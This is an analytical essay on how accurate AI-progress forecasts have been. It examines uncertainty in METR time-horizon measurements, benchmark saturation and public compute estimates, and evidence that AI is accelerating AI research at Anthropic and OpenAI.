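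It's harder to say when the forecast came true at Anthropic. In January 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny put the share of the company's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May. The two figures probably measure different things. If the lower one is the better measure, Anthropic was still approaching 90% some 14 months after the forecast, which fits Todd's rule. But Amodei's forecast was about all code, and Anthropic may not be representative, because most programmers don't work at a company that makes coding agents.

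In a new forecast in January 2026, Amodei said AI might be six to 12 months from handling most or all of software engineers' work. The first part of that window has passed. Agents at OpenAI still failed the majority of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so even 12 months will probably prove too early, at least for unsupervised work.

Todd's rule is a useful description of the past, but it would be hard to prove wrong. Late in 2024, according to Gizmodo, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which did not happen. Allowing three times as long would move his deadline to about the start of 2028. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts a similar official forecast from Anthropic, which told the US government in March 2025 to expect systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026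 or early 2027. That deadline is now very close. AI has arguably met that standard in mathematics, but its weak results at judging research proposals make "most disciplines" doubtful.

### Forecasts of little change

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. They were right, at least about the national totals.

These forecasters deserve credit, because many public figures were predicting more dramatic change. Still, "no large change" is a fairly easy forecast for a quantity that usually moves slowly. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Such a rule does well until something changes, so its success in 2026 is weak evidence that it will succeed in 2028.

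Forecasts of AI's effects have been wrong in both directions, so it would also be too simple to conclude that people underestimate capabilities and overestimate effects. Nearly everyone underestimated revenue, while respondents to the 2025 survey expected public concern to be three times as high as it was. Todd may now have overcorrected on revenue. He thinks his forecast of $225 billion a year for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 could turn out too high.

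### Which questions get counted

The AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI", gives a very different impression from Todd's scorecard. By August 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions, and only one had come true. The failures included Musk's forecast and Amodei's 90%. Both records can be accurate, because public predictions attract attention partly because they are extreme, while a forecasting panel usually asks how far a known number will rise.

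Grading forecasts also takes judgement, and two forecasts for 2025 received different grades on the same facts. The Ledger counts Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year as a miss. *AI 2027* said that coding AIs would work more like employees that year, and its self-assessment rated this as fairly accurate.

Benchmark questions have the opposite bias, toward forecasts that are too low. Scores on a new benchmark usually start low, so they have much more room to rise than to fall. If a score starts at 2% and someone forecasts 32%, the forecast can be at most about 30 points too high, but it can be 68 points too low. Cotra noticed a related problem with her ten tasks, which she had picked partly because they were easy to specify. Such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

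Most of the 2026 results above were scored before the forecasts' deadlines, so they will include too many underestimates. If someone forecasts that a record will reach three hours by December, a higher result in May would show that the forecast was too low, but nobody can know it was too high until the year ends. Todd's revenue forecast may likewise turn out to be an overestimate, but nobody could count it as one in October.

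### Does a run of underestimates justify a correction?

Forecasts of FrontierMath, programming scores and time horizons all depended on whether the fast trend since 2024 would continue, so a forecaster who guessed wrong about that would have missed on all of them. Ten forecasts that all turn out too low are therefore weaker evidence of bias than they would be if the questions were unrelated. In that case the evidence would be strong, because an unbiased forecaster would have only about a one-in-1,000 chance of missing low every time.

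Statisticians have a simple formula for how much information such related results contain:

effective number of results = number of results ÷ (1 + (number of results − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are equivalent to 10 ÷ 5.5, or about two, independent ones. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but if it is near 0.5, ten misses would be weak evidence for a permanent correction.

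The longer-term record is also less one-sided. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that AI experts in an earlier survey had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The State of AI Report, an investment firm's annual review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018 and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

The forecasts for 2025 allow a rough test. Imagine that someone had noticed the underestimates from 2021 and 2022 and decided to raise the odds in every benchmark forecast by half:

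| Benchmark | Median forecast | Corrected forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 92% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 71% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 69% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 50% | 40.7% |

The correction improves two forecasts and makes two worse. It reduces the average error from about 10 points to about 9, so it would hardly have been worth making. It also wouldn't have helped much with the large miss, Todd's FrontierMath forecast for 2026, which it raises from 32% to 41%. The actual result was at least 94%.

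Forecasters who react strongly to the latest evidence can also go back and forth. The *AI 2027* forecasters pushed back their dates for advanced AI during 2025, then moved them earlier again in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of them moved the median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

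Correcting a known mistake makes more sense than adding a fixed amount to every forecast. Todd could identify two errors and stop making them. Cotra could see from a new measurement that much of the growth she had expected for the whole year had already happened. But when progress on her ten tasks was also faster than she had forecast, she didn't think she should automatically raise her odds of more extreme events, such as the near-complete automation of AI research, which she had given a 10% chance of happening in 2026. People she respected had told her in January that those odds were already too high, and success at a video game is weak evidence about them. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found that accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions had almost no relationship to what people believed about long-term risks.

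The tournament supports taking the median of many people's forecasts, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It also supports extending the current trend, since a simple rule that did this was at least as accurate as the median. In early 2025, however, forecasters had two trends to choose from, and they couldn't have used the rule to decide which one to extend.

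## Why is it hard to tell six months from a year?

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours by METR's corrected estimate. From there, the best model's horizon would have to double 1.74 times to reach 40 hours, about a working week. That would take six months if the horizon doubled every 105 days, or a year if it doubled every seven months.

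Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, put it at about three and a half months for recent models, a compromise between three months for the models of 2025 alone and four months for those of 2024 and 2025 together. The essay predicted a return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing and could no longer grow so quickly. A careful forecaster in February could therefore have defended either six months or a year.

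The starting point was uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about a year of progress at the faster rate and two years at the slower one.

| True horizon in February | Time to 40 hours, doubling every 105 days | Time to 40 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 10 months | 20 months |
| 12 hours | 6 months | 12 months |
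| 66 hours | Already passed | Already passed |

The faster forecast was much closer. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November update found GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI announced that model in September, seven months after Opus 4.6. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the two models' horizons aren't strictly comparable.

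### From capability errors to timing errors

A simple rule converts an error in measuring capability into an error in timing:

timing error = capability error ÷ rate of progress

Dividing the error in a time-horizon estimate, in doublings, by the rate of progress, in doublings per month, gives the forecast error in months. If a model's true horizon is half the published figure, the estimate is off by one doubling, so the forecast will be off by three and a half months at the faster rate or seven at the slower one. The same measurement error therefore shifts the forecast less when progress is fast, but fast progress also makes measurement errors larger, because models become too capable for the tests to measure accurately.

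The rule can overstate the problem, because errors shared by all models partly cancel in a trend. Suppose METR's testers were slow, making every published horizon twice as long as it should be. The published figure rises from 12 hours to 40 while the true one rises from 6 to 20. Both grow at the same rate, so the error doesn't change a forecast of when the published figure will reach 40 hours. It matters only to someone who needs the true figure to reach 40, which takes one more doubling.

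ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moves by less than 10%, which supports this. A 10% error in a six-month forecast is less than three weeks.

Errors that mainly affect the newest models don't cancel in this way. Older models failed nearly all of the long tasks, so a mistake about how long those tasks take people hardly changes the older models' horizons, but it can change the newest models' horizons a lot. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that the available data can't rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the estimated doubling time would be wrong.

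The rule also assumes that each doubling is an equal step. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. For time horizons, the assumption is least accurate for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks that take people more than 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of the time taken, so the rule is more reliable for current models than it was for those of 2024.

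### How long a slowdown could go unnoticed

The further away a capability is, the more uncertainty about the rate of progress affects its predicted date. The two doubling times differ by three and a half months, so each remaining doubling adds three and a half months to the gap between the dates they predict.

A change in the rate of progress takes months to detect. Suppose the doubling time for the best time horizon rose tomorrow from three and a half months to seven. After three and a half months, the best horizon would be 1.4 times today's instead of twice. After seven months, it would be twice today's instead of four times. Only then would the shortfall reach a factor of 2, which is about the usual error in METR's estimate for a single model. Measuring several models on the same tasks would reveal the change sooner, but a forecaster could easily spend half a year not knowing whether progress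 had slowed.

Past changes in the rate of progress have been hard to confirm for similar reasons. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics that mostly cover programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML, a benchmark it ran without external tools. It had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* disagreed about the time horizons. One thought that 80% horizons had already returned to their old slope, while 50% horizons were still rising fast.

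Fitting a curve that eventually flattens doesn't help. METR points out that the early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where the growth will end.

### Few long tasks and estimated human times

The first source of error METR lists is its choice of tasks. In March it had about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours. The result therefore depends heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. The table converts this and other errors into time, using the rule above. The first three rows are METR's figures and the last two are ErnestScribbler's.

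| Source of error | Possible change in the horizon | Timing error at the faster rate | Timing error at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| Shape of the fitted curve (50% horizon) | Up to 35% lower | 2 months | 4 months |
| Shape of the fitted curve (80% horizon) | Up to 100% higher | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| Systematic error in human times | A factor of 2.3 either way | 4 months | 8 months |
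| Counting people's failed attempts | 28% to 47% higher | 1 to 2 months | 2.5 to 4 months |

One shouldn't add these up, because some of them overlap and the last two, which affect all models, would partly cancel in a trend. Still, almost any one of them is large enough to make it hard to tell six months from a year at the slower rate.

Human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian say about four people typically attempt each task, but METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Cotra says these estimates are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

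Better data would take a lot of skilled work to collect. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take four weeks, so timing people on 50 such tasks would take about four person-years. In a LessWrong discussion, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one commenter says that METR's existing, incomplete data already took several researcher-years. Four people would need about a year to time the new tasks. At the faster rate, the best horizon would grow about tenfold in that year, so the tasks might already be too short by the time the data was ready.

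### Saturation and METR's November update

METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used until the autumn. Its formula shows why. If a test has 30 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and the slope is 1, a model whose horizon rises from 16 hours to 32 goes from 15 expected successes to 20. A model whose horizon rises from 64 hours to 128 goes from 24 to about 27. Both horizons doubled, but the second improvement is much harder to distinguish from luck. This is also why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so lopsided. Its results were good enough to make a horizon of three hours very unlikely, but there weren't enough hard tasks to rule out 60 hours.

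Kinniment and colleagues presented METR's November update in a post whose title ends "and are getting harder to measure". The update's longer tasks allow it to measure more capable models, but the task lengths are estimates, and a program can't score the open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

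Results like these are hard to use in a forecast because, when no evaluation is useful, nobody can tell whether the models are one improvement away from designing a useful one or very far from it. Experts can judge the work, but they are slow and may disagree. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said that much more work was needed.

The update can also be used to check horizons inferred from other benchmarks. The 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September that Naam criticised would normally imply a 50% horizon of 100 to 160 hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is well below that, at about a working week. The difference is one and a half to two doublings, or five to seven months of progress at the faster rate. Some of the difference may be because the new tasks are messier. If METR's figure is right and progress continues at the same rate,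 the best horizon will be about 80 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours would then be far too low, and her revised guess of over 100 hours slightly too high.

### New task sets and corrections

Replacing a saturated set of tasks creates another difficulty, because the old and new scales may not match. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, partly because some of the others were no longer available. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals.

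Small changes that all tilt the same way can still alter the trend. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems measured on both versions of the scale. Two systems that were one doubling apart on the old scale were about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one. With no change in the models, this difference would shorten a doubling time of seven months to 5.8 months, and a forecast of a year to ten months.

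The estimate of 1.2 comes from only seven systems, and its 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa calculates that a comparison this small can reliably detect only stretches of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% stretch would take around 31 systems. Even the top of the interval would shorten seven months only to five. So the new tasks may explain part of the apparent acceleration since 2024, but not a drop to three and a half months.

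Ordinary mistakes also add to the uncertainty. METR first estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at over 14 hours, then corrected a statistical error in March, which lowered the estimate to about 12. That difference equals about three weeks of progress at the faster rate and seven weeks at the slower one.

### Elicitation

Evaluators can also underestimate a model by running it in agent software that doesn't suit it. In the same LessWrong discussion, some people argued that OpenAI's models do better in Codex, the company's own agent software, than in other agent software. Another commenter replied that METR had compared Codex and Claude Code with its own agent software and found no significant difference.

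That result may not apply to every test or model. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 raised its odds of success fourfold. If the odds on that benchmark normally doubled every three and a half months, a forecaster who saw only the lower score would have expected the higher one seven months later, although the model could already achieve it.

Estimates also depend on how precisely tasks are specified. When Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra noted that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Such projects would take a person weeks or months. The agents' work wasn't perfect, but it was better than the measured horizon suggested. Cotra thought agents might already have a horizon of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. AI might therefore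 have reached 100-hour tasks already, or not until the next year, depending on how detailed the instructions were.

### Releases come in steps

The public sees capability grow in jumps, when new models are released. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was about 12 hours, compared with under 5 for the older model. That is a gain of 1.3 doublings, while the faster rate would have predicted 0.7. If a company releases a model every three months, a capability that emerges just after one release may not reach the public until the next, and three months is a large error in a six-month forecast.

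Forecasters also have to decide whether each advance is a change in the trend. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but seemed to be on trend on Epoch AI's version. A reader pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic data, which someone had converted to Epoch AI's scale to compare it with other companies' models. So Mythos was a big jump for Anthropic but may have been a normal one for the industry.

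Todd thought Anthropic might have caught up after lagging behind on the index, or used much more computing power than usual, which it couldn't keep doing. Either way, the next model would show a smaller gain. But he couldn't rule out that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in which case the next gains could be just as large.

He proposed using METR's upcoming measurement of Mythos as a test. If the model was as far ahead as Anthropic's index suggested, its 80% horizon should be around six hours. In May, METR measured three hours, which was half that but twice the previous record, so the result didn't settle the question either.

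### What outsiders can't see

Companies also have models they haven't released. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos for months before METR published the model's time horizon. METR was able to study the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this access as unprecedented, and most forecasters have nothing like it.

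Public measurements are missing even for some released models. METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measured time horizon. In October, Nguyen and Fithian noted that the chart still ended with Mythos, which METR had added five months earlier. Anyone extending the trend to forecast the next six months was therefore starting from a data point that was already five months old.

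Costa's audit looked at how well the public evidence supports dated forecasts. It covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Costa had planned to forecast AI milestones, but found that the necessary data didn't exist. Many forecasts assume that capability grows with the computing power used in training, so they need measures of both for the same systems. Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose developers publish the trained model, had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system released in 2026.

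The evidence also depends heavily on METR, whose time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. Costa doesn't blame METR for this, and says that its openness about its limitations made the audit possible. But the 52 results come from one set of tasks, so they aren't independent, and any peculiarity in that set may affect them all. Costa recommends that anyone publishing a dated forecast state which version of a benchmark they used, how they linked it to earlier versions, and how many independent sources support the forecast. They should also test their method on past data, under rules fixed in advance.

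Outsiders' estimates of training compute were often wrong. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent gains. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, notes that the figure includes post-training. A reply points out that the largest models could have used more, because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

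Misjudging how much computing a model took to train can easily shift a forecast by half a year. If outsiders think a model needed 3 × 10^26 operations when it needed 10^26, they will expect a smaller company to need three times as much computing as it does to match the model. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, and at that pace a threefold saving takes about seven months. So outsiders who expect the smaller company to wait for better algorithms would put its success about seven months too late.

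Developers can probably forecast their own next model better than outsiders can, because they know their computing budgets and can test models before release. But they don't always share the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even with full access, METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret much of it.

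### Extrapolation and first principles

All these difficulties affect forecasts that extend a trend. The main alternative is to ask what AI could do in principle, given the computing power, data and training methods a task requires. Erdil recommends this approach for tasks AI can't yet do.

Erdil gives several examples of extrapolation failing. In one, the Harvard Business Review published a table in 2016 in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table didn't include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics, so anyone who extrapolated from the abilities it listed would have missed the most important ones of the following decade.

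Erdil's own estimate, from March 2025, starts with the human brain. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived about a billion seconds, so 10^24 operations should be enough to train a human-level system. Developers had already used more than that, and had enough data for most tasks, but they lacked a learning method as good as the brain's. Erdil assumed that finding one could take anywhere from about 10^30 operations of total research computing, a high estimate of what developers had used so far, to 10^45, an upper limit based on evolution. Each tenfold step in between was equally likely to be enough. If developers used a thousand times more computing by 2030, they would cover three of the 15 steps, which gives a 20% chance of finding the method by then. Erdil halved this to allow for errors in the model, but thought the real chance was significantly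 higher, because a worse method could compensate with more computing.

We can't use this kind of reasoning to tell six months from a year, because it gives the same chance for every six-month period. Three steps in about five years is 0.3 steps every six months, or a 2% chance before the halving. The method is better for predicting which tasks AI will learn sooner. Erdil argued that scientific reasoning would be easier to automate than perception and movement, because evolution has given people much better methods for perception and movement. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that prediction, though the argument gave no reason to expect them in that particular year.

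A forecaster can use both approaches for the same task. While models always fail at it, the forecaster can reason from first principles about whether it is likely to be feasible within several years. Once models sometimes succeed, the forecaster can start to estimate dates by extrapolating.

### What can be forecast six months ahead

The best candidates are tasks that AI already completes more than half the time. The table shows how long models would take to reach 80% success from different starting points if the odds of success double each time the horizon doubles.

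| Success rate now | Time to 80% at the faster rate | Time to 80% at the slower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27 months | 53 months |
| 20% | 14 months | 28 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 14 months |
| 65% | 4 months | 8 months |

The two rates give dates more than two years apart for a task at 2%, but only four months apart for a task at 65%. Four months is still a large gap, but it is often small enough for planning. Scores that combine many benchmarks are also fairly predictable, because surprises on individual tests partly average out. Cotra's January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was only slightly too low, while her time-horizon forecast for the same year failed within weeks.

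More distant milestones are still hard to date. Kwa and colleagues were interested in a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. If the best horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, that milestone is about two doublings away and would arrive around April 2027 at the faster rate or around November 2027 at the slower one.

Forecasters can often give a more useful answer by fixing the date and predicting the success rate. If models succeeded at half of METR's 40-hour tasks in September, the same assumptions imply that by March 2027 they will succeed at about 64% of them at the slower rate of progress and 77% at the faster one. A firm whose work resembles METR's tasks could plan for that range without knowing which rate of progress is right. Forecasters can't make this calculation for designing evaluations, because METR's staff have not yet seen a model succeed at it.

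## What happens to forecasts when AI speeds up AI research?

Most short-range forecasts extend a trend at a fixed rate. This works less well once AI systems do some of the research that produces their successors. A better model speeds up research, which produces the next model sooner, and that model can speed up research again. The forecaster then has to predict the rate of progress as well as its direction.

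In the extreme case, an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic calls this "recursive self-improvement" and says that it hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable. Milder forms already exist. Anthropic also reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The useful quantity for a forecaster is research acceleration, which is how many times faster AI progress is than an earlier reference rate. The speedup comes partly from AI doing some of the research.

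### One milestone at three speeds

Suppose a milestone is two years away at the old rate of progress. If AI has doubled that rate and it then stays constant, the milestone is 12 months away. If the doubled rate instead doubles again after each year's worth of progress, measured at the old rate, the first year's worth takes six months and the second takes three, so the milestone is nine months away.

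| Distance at the old rate | Rate stays the same | Rate has doubled once | Rate keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 4 years | 48 months | 24 months | 11 months |
| 8 years | 96 months | 48 months | 12 months |

In the last column, each year's worth of progress takes half as long as the one before, so the total never exceeds 12 months. This would mean unlimited progress within a year, which is impossible, so the doubling has to stop at some point. The result also depends heavily on how strong the loop is. If the rate rose by only 25% with each year's worth of progress, the eight-year milestone would take 25 months.

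For the first six months, a rate of progress that has doubled once looks the same as one that doubles every six months. After nine months, AI has made 18 months' worth of progress at the old rate in the first case and 24 in the second, so the faster path has already reached the two-year milestone by the time anyone can see the difference. To distinguish them earlier, a forecaster needs evidence about why progress sped up, most of which is inside the AI companies.

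### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

The most direct public evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there during that period. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

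Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team didn't try out any unreleased models. But it knew when each one had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could put these models on the same timeline as public ones.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

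| METR's estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 might have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

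Including unreleased models raised the estimate of how much AI progress has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would be consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the rate of progress. The internal models make that hard to believe. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. A milestone two years away at the old rate is 15 months away at 1.63 times that rate and 13 months away at 1.9 times, so the difference between the two faster rates doesn't matter much for planning.

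It matters more whether AI caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. In late 2025, when the acceleration began, other factors probably played a large part. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

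Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is plausible, since a list of what sped up its research would be useful to any competitor. Outsiders can still criticise the benchmark trend, but they mostly have to take the explanation of its cause on trust.

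### Did Anthropic's rate double only once?

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist disputes METR's explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. The user points out that progress in OpenAI's models also sped up about twofold, but that this happened in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. Perhaps each company got a single doubling from large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it later. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, so they may not have caused Anthropic's either.

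If this is right, Anthropic's rate has doubled once, and there is no particular reason to expect it to double again. METR's view is compatible with part of the argument, since METR thinks factors other than AI contributed a lot in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has kept progress fast since then. METR saw internal data on this and nostalgebraist didn't, which is a good reason to lean towards METR's view, but the 80% figure still shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

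### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Two weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

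This loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next piece of text. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14% a year.

A sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean capabilities are improving seven times as fast, since loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, OpenAI's loss has broken its trend while broad capability indexes have not. To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open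 AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The break may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited all at once from two years of research and unused computing power. At the new rate, loss falls as much in six months as it did in three and a half years at the old one. Two years of delayed work could explain this only if the old rate was slower than normal, which it would have been if pretraining was stuck. If gw is right, the fast decline should end once OpenAI has caught up.

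Sceptics need a separate explanation for each company, because late reinforcement learning can't explain OpenAI's loss and delayed pretraining can't explain Anthropic's index. Help from AI could have contributed to both, which is some evidence for the loop, though companies do sometimes have good years for unrelated reasons.

### How much faster do researchers have to work?

Cotra (2026), who took no part in METR's assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two.

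AI capabilities grow because developers use more computing power in training and find better algorithms. Suppose each contributes half of the growth. AI assistance speeds up only algorithmic progress, so algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth. If algorithms contributed two thirds of the growth, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

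Finding better algorithms requires researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, which in a standard economic model means that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' speed. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new rate. Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold after several months of rapid progress. That would be as if each researcher experienced ten days for every day that passed outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to divide up the work and coordinate. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold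 on average, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The same assumptions show how hard it is to go faster still. If computing power and algorithms each contribute half of the growth, and one leaves out the using up of easy ideas, then:

overall speed-up = ½ + ½ × √(researchers' speed-up)

| Researchers' speed-up | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
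| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 25 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 |

Making researchers nine times as fast doubles the rate of progress, but making them a hundred times as fast raises it to only 5.5 times the original rate. So AI could speed up researchers enormously while speeding up capability gains only moderately. Progress could still keep accelerating if each new model speeds up researchers by a large enough factor. In Cotra's naive extrapolation, the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within a year.

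### How forecasters reacted

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives this number, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

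The group's main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the forecasters expect it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

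Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
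| Extending employees' own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

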